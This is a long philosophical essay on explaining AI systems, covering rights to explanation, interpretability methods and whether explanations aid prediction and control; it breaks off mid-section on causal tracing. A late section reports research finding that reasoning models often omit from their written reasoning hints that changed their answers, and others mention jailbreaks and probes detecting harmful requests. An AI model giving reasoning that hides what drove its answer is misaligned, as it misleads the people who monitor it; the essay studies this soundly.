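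Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations for *informed self-advocacy*, which includes having a say in the rules, adapting to them to get what they want, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She claims a right to explanation only against institutions that have power over people and that people can't reasonably avoid. In her view, such an institution isn't legitimate or fair if the people subject to it can't advocate for themselves in these ways.

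Adapting to the rules is a kind of control. A rejected borrower who learns that the bank looks at her debts can try to reduce them. Unlike the engineer, though, she gains control over her own prospects, not over the model. Holding someone to account has even less to do with prediction and control. A fired teacher may have no interest in predicting other dismissals and no hope of changing the model, but she can still want to show that her dismissal was wrong.

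Krishnan might reply that independent auditors could check the model and protect everyone without explaining anything to anyone. Vredenburgh answers a similar objection with the case of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint and filed one.

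Evidence was enough for Behm, but Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if his father had not been a lawyer. Most people who learned that they had scored "red" would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether that had anything to do with the job. They could judge this only if the employer said why it considered the test relevant.

She is asking for a justification here, which is often what matters most to a person who has lost a job. A true causal account of Behm's rejection might be that his answers put him below a cutoff. He could accept that account and still ask why there should be such a cutoff. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues also treat moral justification as a separate question. They argue that calls for explainability may be misplaced when they focus on how hard it is to see inside a model.

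Vredenburgh doesn't think people usually need the details of the computation. The Australian government used a program to find welfare recipients who owed it money. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the program spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns 26,000 dollars in half the year and nothing in the other half, when she claims benefits. The program would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and send her a debt notice, even though she had reported her income truthfully. To see the mistake, she only needs to know that the program averaged her income.

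This also answers part of the objection that explanations would cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh asks them to provide the general rules, the reasons for them, what people can usually do to meet them, and free help from experts. General rules are less useful when a model is very complex, because a simple statement of them may be wrong about the case in dispute. She relies on techniques that approximate a complex model with a simpler one, so her proposal depends on how good the approximations are.

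*No right to an explanation* rejects her conclusion, arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Even if that is correct, explanations could still be worth having for the purpose she describes, because people have a right to a benefit only if it is important enough to impose a duty on someone else.

### Whose question is it?

Zachary Lipton complained in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) that machine-learning researchers kept justifying their work by saying that doctors wouldn't accept an unexplained diagnosis, yet few of them had asked doctors what they wanted to know. He added that some demands may be impossible to meet. For example, no method of interpreting a statistical model will satisfy a borrower who wants to see that the lender's program understands what a loan is.

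Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a similar mismatch. They found that most research on explainable AI produced a simpler model that approximates the complicated one, either everywhere or only near a particular case. They compare these simpler models to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which engineers can rely on because they know where it is inaccurate. An expert who knows the limits of a simplified model can use it to answer what-if questions, but a layperson who receives it as the explanation may apply it where it is wrong.

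Their example, taken from the computer scientist Tim Miller, is about insects. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If we tell him it has three wings, he will probably think it is a bee that has lost one, but if we tell him it has two, he may decide it is a fly. A simplified model that gives wings a single fixed weight can't represent both reactions, so the weight depends on which changes the researcher chose to look at.

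Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on research into everyday explanation to say that an answer to a why-question should explain why one thing happened rather than another, mention only a few relevant causes, and be part of a conversation in which the person can ask further questions. They point to methods that search for the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the result. If x is the person's data, f the model, T the result the person wanted, and d a measure of distance, these methods look for data c such that f(c) is equal or close to T and d(c, x) is as small as possible.

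Suppose a bank's model subtracts twice an applicant's debt from her income, both in thousands, and approves loans at 15 or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 10. She would have got the loan with an income of 35 or a debt of 7.5. If the method measures distance by adding up the changes, it will return the change in debt, because 2.5 is less than 5. That doesn't help her if she can't pay off any debt this year but has been offered a better job. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a single alternative may not be one the person cares about.

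The answer about her debt is also only about the model. She can't learn from it whether people with less debt are more likely to repay, so she could follow the advice and still be just as likely to default. For this reason Vredenburgh wants institutions to tell people what generally causes the *outcome* that the rules are meant to favour, such as repaying a loan. An applicant who only wants this loan may prefer to hear about the model, but one who suspects the bank's rule is foolish also needs to know what causes people to repay.

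Whoever gives an explanation has interests too. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a company could choose explanations that discourage people from objecting, for instance by citing a harmless-sounding feature that stands in for a legally protected one. This risk is greatest when the company is trying to make people trust the system.

Some people affected by a model's decision want to know how the model was built. In Kasirzadeh's *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021), an algorithm recommends rejecting Nora, a competent job candidate. Its designers could tell her that Aron, whose CV is much like hers, was accepted because he had stayed longer in his jobs. But Nora might want to know whom the company used as examples of good employees, or why it chose to represent people by these measurements. Kasirzadeh points out that most explanation methods cover only the features and how the model uses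 them. Nora could learn from such a method what the model relied on and still not know why anyone should trust its prediction.

*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper, starts with a developer and a regulator who study the same chart of which features mattered and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual standards for such charts cover how well they fit the model, but not whether they answer the question someone asked. The paper finds the same problem in Hempel's account of explanation. It recommends a property it calls *hospitality*. A hospitable record of a decision gives a separate, labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions and shows any disagreement between the answers.

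For an asthmatic patient, such a record might show that the model predicted a low risk for him because of his asthma, that patients like him survived because of intensive care, and that he should therefore not go home. "Low risk" alone would hide the conflict between the prediction and the right treatment. Under the proposal, somebody must still decide which questions are legitimate, and an institution that decides alone could leave out questions it would rather not answer.

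### When scientists use a model they can't explain

Scientists usually want to understand the world, and care about the model mainly as a way to do that. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on how much they can learn from a model is *link uncertainty*, rather than the model's complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing they are studying.

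She begins with a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours, for example, stayed only if at least three were of its kind. Once every coin met the threshold, the board was segregated, even though the threshold was below half.

Anybody can understand how this works. But at first there was no evidence that such preferences drive real people's moves, so the model showed only how segregation *could* arise. Years later, empirical studies provided limited evidence that they do. The model then explained more about real cities, although nobody understood the model itself any better. The explanation is also the same whether somebody runs the model with coins or on a computer, whatever the programming language.

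The readable pneumonia model supports Sullivan's view that transparency isn't enough. We can see exactly what it does with chest pain, but we lack evidence about why those patients survived. It is less clear that scientists can do without understanding the model. If a network detects pneumonia from a mark that the old X-ray machine leaves on its images, evidence about lungs won't connect the network to the disease. Scientists have to find out what the network relies on before they can look for the right evidence.

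Sullivan seems to accept this, and later wrote that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on and how well outside evidence supports them, not the inner details of how it works. On this view, a biologist doesn't need to follow the model's arithmetic, but she does need part of an explanation of the model to explain the disease.

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is a harder case. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* notes that AlphaFold is extraordinarily accurate but provides no explanatory model that a person could understand. The article compares this to the epicycles that let astronomers predict the planets' motions for a thousand years without understanding them. Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science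 has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, is more welcoming and sees no reason to insist that simple theories must cover all of reality.

The comparison with epicycles is only partly fair. AlphaFold doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does, but the shape it predicts can explain other things, such as why a drug binds to one protein and not another. The why regress is harmless here too, so a biologist can use the predicted shape to understand such things without understanding AlphaFold, as long as the shape is right.

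How she can know that it is right is a separate problem. Zakharova (2025) argues that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque to humans if it is properly integrated into the collective work of science. But Zakharova also observes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that scientists mostly don't test the predictions. Instead, they take them at face value for further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, and do experiments much later.

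AlphaFold's record on proteins whose shapes scientists had already measured is good evidence of how well it will predict the shapes of similar proteins, but weaker evidence for unusual ones. A researcher who doesn't know what the predictions depend on will find it hard to tell which proteins count as unusual. If a drug based on a prediction fails in the laboratory, she may have to measure the protein's shape to find out whether an error in the prediction caused the failure, and she still won't know which other predictions have the same error.

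## When does an account of a neural network explain it?

A researcher can have a whole neural network on her computer and still have no idea what its predictions depend on. She can predict its output for any input by running it, read every intermediate number exactly, repeat an experiment and get the same result, and change any part to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare her to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. They call interpretability a "strange science" because its researchers already have the kind of exact formulas that other scientists try to find from observations, but must still experiment to understand them.

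Suppose a doctor asks why a network found pneumonia in an X-ray, and the researcher gives him a copy of the network. The copy will predict what the original does with any X-ray, and he can test any change on it. But he still doesn't know why it found pneumonia, because he can't take in all the arithmetic at once. In most sciences, accurate predictions suggest that somebody has understood something. But anyone can predict what a network will do by running it, so accurate predictions are evidence of understanding only if they come from a simpler account.

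### Matching the answers and matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of what it does, which researchers can try to extract. They reason that the world has regularities, so the training data have them too, and a network that does well on new examples must have learned some of them. The structure that formed inside the network as it learned them is the reason for its outputs. They call the ideal explanation in terms of this structure the *ur-explanation*.

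Such an explanation describes computations on *representations*. A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from an input, and a representation is a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as a wheel in a photograph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a pattern to represent something. We must be able to tell from the pattern whether the photograph shows a wheel. Removing that information must make the network worse at its task, such as recognising cars. And the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so inserting it while the network processes a photograph of a table must make the network more likely to act as if there were a wheel.

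An account has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if it also gets there by the same steps. For each layer *i* of the network, let xᵢ be the network's activations and sᵢ the activations that the account says it should have. The account is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i.

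Suppose a network multiplies 12 by 15 and gets 180. On one account, it adds 12 × 10 to 12 × 5; on another, it halves the 12, doubles the 15 and multiplies 6 by 30. Both accounts give the right output for every such multiplication. If the network's activations represent 120 and 60 on the way to the answer, only the first account faithfully explains how the network gets it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that how closely an explanation must match the network depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who must guarantee that a system will never make a certain mistake needs a closer match than one who only wants to nudge its behaviour.

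One definition of mechanistic interpretability requires its explanations to have four properties. An explanation is *model-level* if it is about the neural network itself and not the software around it. In a chatbot, that software includes a rule for choosing words from the network's probabilities, and may include a search tool. An explanation is *ontic* if it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. An explanation is *causal-mechanistic* if it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real atoms but leaves out the steps. An explanation is *falsifiable* if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

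These marks exclude many good explanations. Peter Lipton's missing spoon explains why he is eating with a stick, though it is not part of a continuous chain of causes. A borrower who learns that the bank would have approved her loan if she had had less debt also has an explanation, though it leaves out most of the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such explanations can be useful, and aim only to say which explanations count as mechanistic.

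### Could people understand the explanation?

Even if a network contains an explanation, that explanation might rely on concepts nobody can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these *alien concepts* and distinguish them from concepts that people don't have yet but could learn, as a medical student learns to see things in an X-ray that she couldn't see before.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that alien concepts are rare or unimportant, which they call the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, people could understand everything that matters for the behaviour of such a system, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory, and in its weak form they could understand most of it. They offer no argument for either form, and ask other researchers to state the conjecture precisely and prove or refute it.

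They think that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true. This is right if the aim is to understand whole networks, but many questions are narrower. An engineer who wants to know whether a network relies on a mark left by the old X-ray machine needs to understand only how the network uses that mark, and she could do so even if most of its other concepts were alien to her.

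### The copy is faithful too

The doctor's copy of the network perfectly satisfies explanatory faithfulness, which was supposed to separate real explanations from accounts that merely give the right outputs. The copy's activations equal the original's at every layer. It also has all four marks: it is about the network, refers to weights that really exist, leaves no gaps, and would make false predictions if somebody had copied a weight wrongly.

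In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss nearly the same case, a full record of the network's computation on one input. They point out that this record is a formal proof that the network produces the output it does for that input. They conclude that the record is a valid explanation but not a good one, mainly because it isn't simple.

One thing the copy lacks is compression. On a clock with 59 hours, numbered 0 to 58, a table of all the sums of two numbers has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries. We can replace the table with one rule: add the two numbers, and subtract 59 if the result is 59 or more. Someone who knows the rule understands the sums much better than someone who has memorised the table.

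Compression alone doesn't make something an explanation, though, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore say that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. On its own, this is circular, because we wanted to know what helps people understand. They need an independent description of a good compression, which they try to give with their list of *explanatory virtues*.

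They collect the virtues from four sources. The Bayesian ones, which they take from Wojtowicz and DeDeo, include descriptiveness and co-explanation. Thomas Kuhn's include consistency, simplicity and *fruitfulness*, which they define as the probability an account gives to data that weren't available when somebody devised it. From Hempel they take the appeal to general laws. From the physicist David Deutsch they take the idea that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, which means that any small change makes it worse. More exactly, an account E is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

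log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) measures how complicated E is. An astronomer who adds one more epicycle to fit one more observation makes the data more probable, but pays for it in complexity.

They think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between valid explanations. They say the full record of a computation fails on all three. It is highly complex, it predicts nothing new, and changing one weight slightly usually makes hardly any difference to the network's performance.

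The complaint about a lack of new predictions is fair for the record of a single input, but a copy of the whole network predicts every future output, so their own formula gives it the highest possible mark for fruitfulness. The case against the copy therefore rests largely on simplicity, and they admit that how to measure simplicity in interpretability is still an open question. We could count the things an account mentions, or measure the length of its description or of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures can rank the same accounts differently.

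### Four methods and what they neglect

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to grade four methods. The crudest is *clustering*, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member of each group to predict what the network will do with the rest. Clustering is simple and easy to test, but it doesn't identify the causal steps that produce the network's behavior.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a long dictionary of patterns and rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers use it because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, and they hope that each pattern will stand for only one. They judge the result mainly by how accurately it reproduces the activations and how few patterns it needs. But some of the patterns may have little effect on what the network does next, and a researcher who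 isn't satisfied can always make the dictionary longer. These explanations may therefore be too easy to vary.

In *causal circuit analysis*, researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that does a particular task, and match its components to the steps of an algorithm they understand. They then check that changing a component affects the output in the same way as changing the matching step. They want the circuit to behave like the whole network on that task, to include everything that matters for it, and to include nothing else, though they can't always achieve all three.

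*Compact proofs* evaluate explanations that come from other methods. The researcher turns an explanation into a proof that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. If the network adds on the 59-hour clock, she can prove how accurate it is without any explanation by running all 3,481 sums. If she knows how the network adds, she may be able to prove that it is nearly that accurate with far less computing. A good explanation gives a short proof and a strong guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find this the most promising of the four methods, but say that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

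Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that these methods often neglect simplicity, co-explanation, unification and general laws. For instance, researchers tend to study one circuit at a time and don't usually prefer accounts in which two related tasks share components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a researcher who lists every pattern in a network to a biologist who names every species of beetle but learns nothing about how beetles evolved. Friedman would have agreed, since a longer list of separate facts doesn't reduce the number we must accept without explanation. But the grades are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgments about what each method rewards, and a low grade doesn't show that a method's explanations are false.

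### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a 59-hour clock and found that networks with perfect scores could use different methods. A 12-hour clock is enough to show how the methods differ.

Many of the networks arrange the numbers in a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that does this and then adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm *Clock*.

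They call the other main algorithm *Pizza*, because it uses the inside of the circle. The network finds the point halfway between the two numbers and works out the answer from its direction. For example, 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees, so their midpoint is in the direction of 60 degrees. Doubling this gives 120 degrees, which is where 4 is. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 on a clock. They are at 180 and 300 degrees, so their midpoint is at 240 degrees, and doubling this gives 480 degrees, the same direction as 120.

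Pizza has a weakness that Clock doesn't. If two numbers are opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, the halfway point is the centre of the circle and has no direction. We can see this in the scores that a network gives to each possible answer, the highest of which becomes its output. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for answer c to the sum a + b is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

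Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For the right answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1. The extra factor in Pizza depends on how far apart the two numbers are. These are the scores for the answer 4 when *w* is 30 degrees:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | 1 | 0 |

The real networks compensate for the weakness by using several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

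"It adds the angles" fits the answers of both kinds of network perfectly. To tell the networks apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means distance matters a lot, one network got 0.17 and another 0.85. They also compared how the scores responded to small changes in each of the two inputs. An algorithm that takes an average should respond to both in the same way, while Clock generally should not. Agreement between the responses was 99 per cent in the first network and 33 per cent in the second.

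Zhong and colleagues also removed all but some of the circles from the networks. With one circle left, the first network got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and it failed completely when the numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, while the second network still got everything right. When they used a single circle to predict the first network's scores, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

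This is good evidence that the first network uses Pizza and the second uses Clock, and it shows why an account needs to match the network's steps. Someone who believed that the first network added angles would predict its answers correctly, but would be wrong about which sums it would fail on if somebody damaged it.

The example also shows that behavioural faithfulness depends on how closely we look at the behaviour. Some of these tests used only the scores, which are also outputs. Zhong and colleagues identify Pizza by the pattern in the scores, because the circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated than the simplest version of the algorithm. Only about 34 per cent of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers neatly enough to meet their standard for a circle, and they left most of what the other networks do for later work.

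They could also explain why a network learns one algorithm rather than the other. Clock requires multiplication, which a network can do with a component called attention. Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute without attention. The first network's attention was fixed, so the network couldn't use it to multiply. When Zhong and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing amounts of working attention, the networks with more of it learned Clock instead of Pizza. We couldn't learn this from even a perfect account of how one trained network adds.

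### Many accounts of one network

Zhong and colleagues gave different accounts of different networks. It is more troubling if several accounts fit the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that published inconsistent explanations of what appeared to be the same model. Both explanations seemed valid.

To find out how common this could be, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) used networks small enough for them to check a vast number of possible accounts. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. We can also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

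Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by taking every possible part of the network, removing everything else, and keeping the parts that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. They then looked for every circuit's possible readings, where a reading treats the circuit's units as logical steps, such as AND and OR, and is consistent with the activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average.

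They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where changing the activations always had the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In total, this tiny network had 45,702 accounts that passed the tests, and most were incompatible with one another.

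Larger networks had more accounts. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer accounts, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

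Some of these accounts may not conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two accounts incompatible even if they differ only in where they locate the same algorithm. But a network can contain backups that run the same algorithm in different places, so both accounts may be true. Removing everything outside a circuit shows what that circuit could do alone, which may not be what it does in the intact network.

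Other conflicts may come from describing a unit too coarsely. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count everything above 0.3 as "on", the unit computes OR. If we count everything above 0.7 as "on", it computes AND. Both readings are consistent with the unit, but it is counting the inputs that are 1, so it may be a mistake to ask which of the two it computes.

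Even so, the results are a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who claim that each network has a unique ur-explanation. They adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. They say that if an account predicts a network's activations at each layer, and interventions support it, it is probably close to the ur-explanation. But when thousands of accounts pass the tests, it is no miracle that a given one does. They could correctly reply that their definition, which requires a match at every layer, is stricter than the tests Méloux and colleagues used. But an account that matches perfectly at every layer is just a copy of the network. To get something simpler, we have to ignore some of what the network does, and different researchers can ignore different things.

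Méloux and colleagues point out that several accounts of a network can serve equally well if we only need to predict or control it. If we want to understand how it works, we need more tests. They doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between accounts, since it didn't single one out in their experiments, and suggest that an account should also justify whatever it leaves out. They grant that large language models may be different from their tiny networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why it would.

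### What an experiment on a network can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often claim more than their experiments can support, and that this is why some findings don't hold up in new conditions. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question: which things occur together, what happens if we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

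Their example is a language model that refuses dangerous requests. Suppose a researcher can predict from the activations in one layer whether the model will refuse. This shows that the layer contains information about refusal, but something earlier in the network may affect both the activations and the refusal, as air pressure affects both a barometer and the weather. If she changes the activations and the model refuses more often, she knows that they affect refusal on the requests she tested. But there may be other mechanisms, and the change may not work against new tricks for getting the model to comply.

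The last kind of question is about one occasion. For example, after a user has tricked the model into helping with something harmful, we might ask whether different activations would have made it refuse. Joshi and colleagues consider answers to such questions especially hard to establish, but this seems more true for people than for networks. Nobody can run Smith's life again without his syphilis, but a researcher can give the network the same request again, change the activations and see what it does. It is still hard to say which change to make. To find out what would have happened if the model had *recognised the request as dangerous*, she has to know which activations amount to that recognition and what to hold fixed while she changes them.

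In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as saying more than the methods supported. For example, a paper might say that a layer "encodes" a concept when the evidence was only that someone could predict the concept from the layer. The count depends on how strongly we read such words. Joshi and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign of unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

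Their more important point is that an experiment can only separate things that vary separately in it. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, so we can't tell them apart until we bring a magnet near. Similarly, if every cheerful text a researcher uses is about holidays, a pattern she finds in the model may control whether it writes cheerfully or whether it writes about holidays, and she can't tell which from those texts. She can predict that her explanation may fail on a gloomy text about holidays, so she knows to test it on one.

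### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not explain why they gave that answer. For example, three paragraphs supporting an answer to a medical question may give us excellent reasons to believe the answer and still leave out what led the model to choose it.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent.

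Adding the hint is an intervention, so we have good evidence that it influenced the answer, whatever the model wrote. In most cases, then, the written reasoning left out something that changed the answer. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer models, and anyone who wants to rely on a newer model's reasoning would need to test that model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that models don't reliably describe the process behind their outputs, and suggest treating their written reasoning as epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer it seems to explain. The experiment with hints doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect. The hint may have led the model to write a one-sided argument for A, and the argument may then have led it to answer A. In that case the reasoning helped cause the answer, even though it didn't describe all the causes. A researcher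 could check by changing a step in the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

The result may also depend on how much the model needs to write. A model given a hint can pick the answer without any reasoning. If it has to do a long calculation, it may need to write down the intermediate results to get the answer, and then the text is more likely to contain the real steps. Even when the text mentions the hint, it doesn't necessarily explain the answer, because the hint may have made no difference. To find out whether it did, we would have to remove the hint and ask again.

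## Do explanations of neural networks improve prediction and control?

If explanations help people predict, control and discover things, people with a good explanation of a neural network should do better at these tasks than people without one. But even without an explanation, people can get a network's outputs by running it, change its behaviour by retraining it, and look for its faults by testing it. Researchers call simple methods like these *baselines*. An explanation is useful in practice only if it adds something to the best baseline available.

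### Can people foresee what a classifier will do?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked 1,150 people to predict an image classifier's answers. At the time, the usual explanation was a heat map that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. They tested six ways of making these maps.

Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they first saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, the heat maps. They then guessed the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. One group never saw maps. Another saw maps that marked whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier, to check whether having a map made people pay more attention.

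There were three tasks. One classifier told huskies from wolves, but had learned to do it by looking at the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The last often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half the images were ones the classifier got wrong, so recognising the animal was no help in predicting the answer. These are the percentages of correct guesses, averaged over the three rounds:

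| Task | No map | Irrelevant map | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62 | 59 | 82 |
| Leaves | 75 | 77 | 85 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60 | 56 | 60 |

Three of the six methods helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, and three with the leaves. None helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps failed for the foxes because a map shows which parts of an image affect the classifier's answer, but not which features of those parts matter. A bright patch over the snow is enough to reveal that the classifier relies on snow, but a bright patch over a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the ear's width or its point. They also found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two kinds of image looked alike. This fits Peter Lipton's account of contrasts. To explain why the classifier answered "kit fox" rather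 than "red fox", we need something that differs between the two cases. Both animals have ears, so highlighting an ear doesn't identify that difference.

The study also compared usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness, the drop in the classifier's score when the pixels that a map marks as important are removed. Some of the methods that did best on this measure were the least useful to people. A better faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee that people will predict the classifier's output better.

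The participants were not experts and saw only fifteen images with explanations, so an engineer who spent a week with the maps might learn more. Still, the experiment shows that an explanation can improve prediction a great deal, depending on the question.

### Can a model's internals warn of its mistakes?

Running a network gives us its answer but doesn't show whether the answer is right, which is what a user most wants to know when a language model is given an unfamiliar kind of question. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing what inside a model causes its answers helps predict if they are right. The tasks included manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions.

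Their methods rely on the intermediate steps that produce a model's answers. Suppose a model that is asked for the capital of the country containing Lyon first represents France and then finds Paris. The country is then a variable inside the model, and its value is France. *Counterfactual simulation* checks whether the key variables are present in the model when it answers a given question. *Value probing* uses their values to predict whether the answer will be correct.

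Both methods predicted correctness well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods using internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. We should expect this if those other features were like barometers, which forecast storms only in the usual conditions. The study is good evidence that causal knowledge of a model can improve prediction on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most. But somebody must first find the right variables, which limits the methods' use for tasks that nobody has analysed.

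A cheaper way to read something from a model's internals is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher collects requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations *h* that each produces, and finds weights *w* that make

score = w · h

high for the harmful requests and low for the rest. The dot means that she multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which is why researchers call this probe *linear*.

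Such a probe may learn an accidental feature of its examples, such as that the harmful ones were longer. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a remedy. If each of an autoencoder's patterns stood for one recognisable thing, a probe that used only a few of them might detect harmful intent itself, and so work on new requests. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this. It reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which it said worked really well and took little compute. According to notes on the report, the new requests used *jailbreaks*, or tricks for getting a model to comply, that had not appeared in training.

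Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a similar comparison over many datasets. On average, probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse than plain logistic regression in every set of conditions they tried. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and badly labelled data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong baseline. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, so they probably weren't looking for reasons to dismiss them.

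Their experience casts some doubt on earlier successes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions three from 2024, in which researchers used sparse autoencoders to remove a bias from a classifier, to find undesirable features in a model of people's preferences, and to stop a model writing a particular kind of code. Each study looked at one example in detail, and some researchers chose their baselines more carefully than others.

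Linear probes, which use a model's internal activations, outperformed the method meant to give people more understanding, so these negative results don't show that looking inside a model is useless. A company can use a probe to detect requests that are probably harmful without anyone knowing what the model does with that information.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Work on control in this field began earlier than these tests of prediction. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model will probably continue with "Seattle". *Editing* a model means changing some of its weights so that it gives a different answer, ideally without affecting its other outputs. It seems sensible to find where the model stores the fact and change the weights there.

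Kevin Meng and colleagues had followed this plan, using a method called *causal tracing* to find the fact and a method called ROME to edit it. Tracing has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to its representation of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the recorded activations in one part of the model.

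The tracing effect measures how much of the answer comes back:

tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, activations put back) − P(Seattle | noise).

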